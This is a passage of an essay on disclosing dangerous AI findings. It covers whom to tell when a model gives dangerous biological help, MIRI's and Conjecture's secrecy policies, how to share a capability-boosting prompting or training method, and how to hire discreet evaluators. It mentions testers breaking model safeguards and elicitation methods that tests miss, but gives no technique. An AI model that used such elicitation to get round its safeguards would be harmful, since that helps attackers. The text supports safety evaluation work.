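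If the developer accepts the result but plans to release the model with safeguards that the evaluator considers too weak, the evaluator should give the details to a government office that can act. The testing contract should guarantee the right to do so. If officials do nothing and the release is days away, the evaluator can say publicly that the safety assessment is inadequate, without describing what the model can do. Outsiders couldn't check this statement, so it might achieve little, but it would reveal almost nothing about the finding.

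### The same ability in an open-weight model

It is still worth reporting a finding to the developer of an open-weight model. The developer can't change the copies already in circulation but can take down the official download, which may slow the model's spread a little.

The researcher should also tell biosecurity specialists in government, who can alert health agencies and DNA companies. A few months later, a public warning that freely available models now give dangerous help would give everyone else a reason to prepare. The model's name is the most sensitive detail, because anyone who reads it can download the model that evening. Without the name, an attacker would still have to find out which models give that help. Leaving it out protects less if only three or four open models are strong enough to be plausible candidates, because an attacker can try them all. But the omission hinders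 defenders very little, since they would prepare the same way for any of those models.

A researcher who withholds details could set dates to reconsider that decision, checking every three months or so whether defenders have acted and whether somebody else has published. Otherwise, a temporary silence can become permanent without anyone having chosen it. A deadline for publishing the details would not work as a threat, because nobody can make the repair.

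Pressure on the developer becomes useful again if the developer is about to release a stronger model without testing it, because it can still change a model that nobody has downloaded. The researcher should press for tests privately, then through officials, and then in public, without disclosing the details.

### MIRI's policy of non-disclosure

A safety researcher may also discover a way of training or prompting models that makes them better at something dangerous. The weakness is not in any one product, and those most eager to use the method may be respectable companies that want stronger models. Two AI safety groups have tried to write rules for a similar problem, though they worried mainly about research that might speed up AI in general, rather than about advice on weapons.

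The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that has worked on the risks of advanced AI since the early 2000s. In November 2018 its executive director, Nate Soares, announced in *2018 update* that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety.

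Soares argued that nobody can tell in advance which insights about controlling AI will also make it more powerful. He said an insight might resemble interval arithmetic, which tracks how large the rounding errors in a calculation might be. This makes the results more trustworthy but no faster, so an insight like that would be safe to publish. Or it might resemble probability theory, which can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself but was central to the invention of machine learning. An insight like that might help companies build powerful AI before anyone could control it, and MIRI might need years to find out which kind it had.

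MIRI's researchers had also begun to avoid ideas that might turn out to be dangerous. They reported thinking more freely in closed meetings, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. The new policy let them have an idea, discuss it with colleagues, and consider its dangers before publishing it. Bakerlee and Alexanian give nearly the opposite advice for biology, discouraging even small, trusted groups from looking for dangerous ideas. The difference is reasonable because MIRI was looking for ways to make AI safe and expected any dangerous ideas to be a by-product.

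Soares expected the drawbacks to be substantial. MIRI would find it harder to recruit people, raise money and get criticism from outsiders, and researchers elsewhere could not build on its work. He also accepted that others might waste time rediscovering what MIRI already knew.

Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the main secret project had "largely failed". Soares was unsure whether the problem was too hard, the theory was wrong or the institute had gone about it badly. Most of MIRI's other research was still closed by default. The failure is weak evidence against secrecy, because ambitious research often fails when it is done openly too. But because the project was secret, outsiders could not point out mistakes early and learned little about what had gone wrong.

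Some of MIRI's secrecy predated the policy and applied inside the institute. *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, an essay by a researcher who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, describes an instruction not to ask colleagues what they were working on, in case the answer revealed a secret project. Researchers were instead supposed to talk to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects. One reader thought this made no sense, because MIRI's staff presumably understood the danger better than almost anyone.

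Donors had a similar complaint. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a reader objected that the public couldn't judge work it couldn't see. The reader suggested that for dangerous projects, MIRI could at least disclose the hours spent, the type of project and whether it was still active. An employee replied that secrecy was not the main reason MIRI published no complete list of its work, and that MIRI wanted the freedom to try unusual things without justifying each one. The employee still thought the big research push had been the right bet, but said it had resulted in essentially nothing. A donor in 2019 would have found it very hard to tell whether the research was failing or had produced something too dangerous to publish.

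By then MIRI had changed its strategy. In January 2024, *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* put policy and communication ahead of research and called candour a good default. It did not say whether the 2018 policy still applied.

### Conjecture's three levels of secrecy

Conjecture, a London company founded in 2021 to work on AI safety, adopted a more detailed policy in 2022. Its *Information Hazard Policy* has three levels. Staff may share secret information only with specific people, private information with a loosely defined group, and public information with anyone.

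Making a project secret was easier than lifting the secrecy. Anyone could ask to begin a project as a secret, and the company would normally agree. Downgrading a secret project to private required the consent of every member and of the company's infohazard coordinator, who was also its chief executive. Publishing from a private project required every member's consent and the approval of a strong majority of trusted outsiders. The company based this caution on a calculation. If each of 30 employees has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, there is a 74% chance that all 30 do. If each has a 95% chance, the figure is 21%, and at 90% it is 4%.

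Readers pointed out that a secret became harder to release as more people learned it, because any one of them could refuse. Some also worried that a busy coordinator would hold up projects. Another reader complained that the policy explained who decides but gave little guidance on how to tell whether an idea is dangerous. RAND's later forms give more.

Other critics objected that only the chief executive could see everything. Employees might not know whether their company was speeding up AI, which the policy was meant to prevent. Conjecture withheld the details when it announced a new research plan, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the plan would work.

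Conjecture published the policy partly to encourage others to do the same. It later said that many organisations had been supportive but none had publicly committed to a similar policy. In biosecurity, Bakerlee and Alexanian included it in their 2024 list of recommended resources.

Conjecture's "meta-honesty" rule deserves wider use. It asked employees not to volunteer that they had a secret, but to admit, if someone asked directly, that a policy prevented them from answering. Outsiders who ask then at least know that something is missing.

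### What to do with a dangerous method

The experience of both groups suggests keeping only a few findings secret, and only until a set date. Many training improvements make a model slightly better at everything, including a few dangerous things. A researcher who hid all of those improvements would, like MIRI, leave most of their work unpublished. Secrecy is easier to justify if a method improves a dangerous ability much more than ordinary ones, or gives that ability to people with little money or skill.

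Before writing up such a method, the researcher should ask one or two colleagues to look for mistakes, partly because of the unilateralist's curse. The researcher should then tell the people who test models. They need the method itself, not just a warning, because a test that leaves out the best available method will make a model look safer than it is.

A prompting method should go to the safety teams at the main developers and to the government institutes, under a confidentiality agreement. The developers' models already exist, so they would mostly learn what those models can do. A training method needs more care, because a developer could use it to build a more dangerous model. The researcher should start with government or independent testers, and involve a developer only if it agrees to use the method for testing alone. Such a promise is hard to enforce, which is a good reason to share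 the method with few recipients.

The researcher can say publicly that standard tests underestimate a certain ability, and by roughly how much. Even this may give other researchers a clue, as the first announcement about contagious bird flu did, so the public statement should leave out the kind of method used.

The method will probably not stay secret forever. Bakerlee and Alexanian point out that good ideas can take surprisingly long to reappear. Darwin, for example, worked out natural selection about 20 years before Wallace did. AI researchers probably can't count on such a long delay, because so many people are working on the same models and using AI to help. A review every six months seems about right, and it should include someone from outside the group with the power to recommend release. The researcher can publish in full once somebody else has done so, or once safeguards hold up against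 the method. If a developer uses the method to build a more dangerous model without adequate safeguards, the researcher should go to the government without waiting for the next review.

### Habits that help and habits that harm

AI companies need people with some of the habits common in computer security. Safeguards that worked last month may fail on a new model, so somebody has to keep trying to break them, even after a hundred unsuccessful attempts. Testers also need to report problems quickly and persist when a company doesn't answer.

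Other habits from software security do harm when the subject is biology. Suppose a tester has shown that a model will help with a forbidden biological task. A software researcher would instinctively find out how far the weakness goes, build a demonstration that nobody can dismiss, and explain the method so that others can find similar flaws. Doing this here would produce better and better instructions for causing harm. If the company needs more proof, the tester can use a harmless substitute task. The tester should explain the method only to people who will repair the safeguard or test the repair.

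In *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture*, Kaufman says it is sad that people in biosecurity can't all talk about what worries them most, because they could move faster if they did. He still thinks the field's level of caution is about right.

But a demonstration in biology is sometimes worthwhile. In 2006 journalists showed that they could order fragments of a viral genome from a DNA company, and a newspaper published the story. Bakerlee and Alexanian think this disclosure probably did more good than harm. It exposed a weakness in how companies checked their orders that they could fix.

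People trained to keep dangerous findings quiet can make the opposite mistake of telling too few people. Suppose an evaluator with a biosecurity background notices that a company has accidentally switched off the biological filter for one of its products. The evaluator remembers that publicity attracts attackers, so they write nothing down and consult a senior colleague, who praises their discretion. Neither tells the company. An engineer could have switched the filter back on within an hour, but it stays off until a malicious customer discovers the gap.

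The evaluator was careful in every other way but didn't tell anyone who could fix the problem. Bakerlee and Alexanian don't recommend such silence. They tell readers to "be an agent, not a unilateralist", and accept that careful disclosure to people who can develop a defence is sometimes right. But a newcomer who hears ten warnings against talking for every reminder to act could easily conclude that silence is always safe. Officials may make the same mistake with DNA companies, as 80,000 Hours' Expert 5 complained.

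### What an employer can look for

An organisation that hires people to test dangerous models needs staff who can judge when to publish a finding and when to keep it quiet. An interviewer can look for this by describing two findings, which might be a switched-off filter and a biological weakness that nobody can repair for years. Candidates who would publish both, or keep quiet about both, are applying a habit without looking at the facts. The interviewer can then ask whom they would tell, what they would leave out, what they would do if nobody replied for two weeks, and what would change their mind.

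Expert 10 says that people should never share sensitive information to look smarter, more important or provocative. Expert 8 is irritated by colleagues who find a frightening paper and then write another explaining exactly how to misuse it. Expert 7 criticises the secrecy but still keeps the secrets, which shows that people can be discreet without agreeing with the rules. An employer might value someone who openly argues with the rules but still follows them, because that person can help to improve them.

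It is harder to find out whether a candidate can keep a secret. Candidates who try to prove their discretion by describing secrets they have kept reveal some of them, so politely declining to give details is probably a better sign. Conjecture leaned towards not hiring people who have difficulty keeping secrets, but acknowledged in its policy that it couldn't rely on applicants to say so, because most people can't predict how they would behave.

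Formal vetting can also fail. Bakerlee and Alexanian cite Aldrich Ames, a spy, and Bruce Ivins, the US Army scientist whom investigators blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters. They also cite people who were merely reckless, including American soldiers who exposed nuclear weapons secrets through flashcard apps.

All this advice comes from experience and a few memorable cases. Neither Bakerlee and Alexanian nor the experts at 80,000 Hours report testing whether an interviewer's judgement predicts how someone later handles a dangerous finding. This would be hard to test, because serious leaks are rare and there is nothing to observe when someone keeps a secret well.

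Even a good test would have limits. Suppose 5 out of 100 applicants would eventually leak something serious, and an interview screens out four of them but also 19 of the 95 reliable applicants. Of the 77 who pass, one would leak, which cuts the rate from 5% to 1.3%. But 19 of the 23 people rejected were reliable, and a team of 30 hired this way would still have about a one in three chance of including someone who would leak. Real interviews are probably less accurate than this.

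Employers therefore get more protection from limiting how many people see each dangerous result than from trying to hire only perfect people. They also need staff to admit mistakes while there is still time to contain them. Conjecture threatened to dismiss anyone who leaked a secret on purpose, but promised leniency for most honest mistakes. It also named two colleagues whom staff could talk to in confidence, because it thought people who felt stressed or isolated were more likely to give a secret away.
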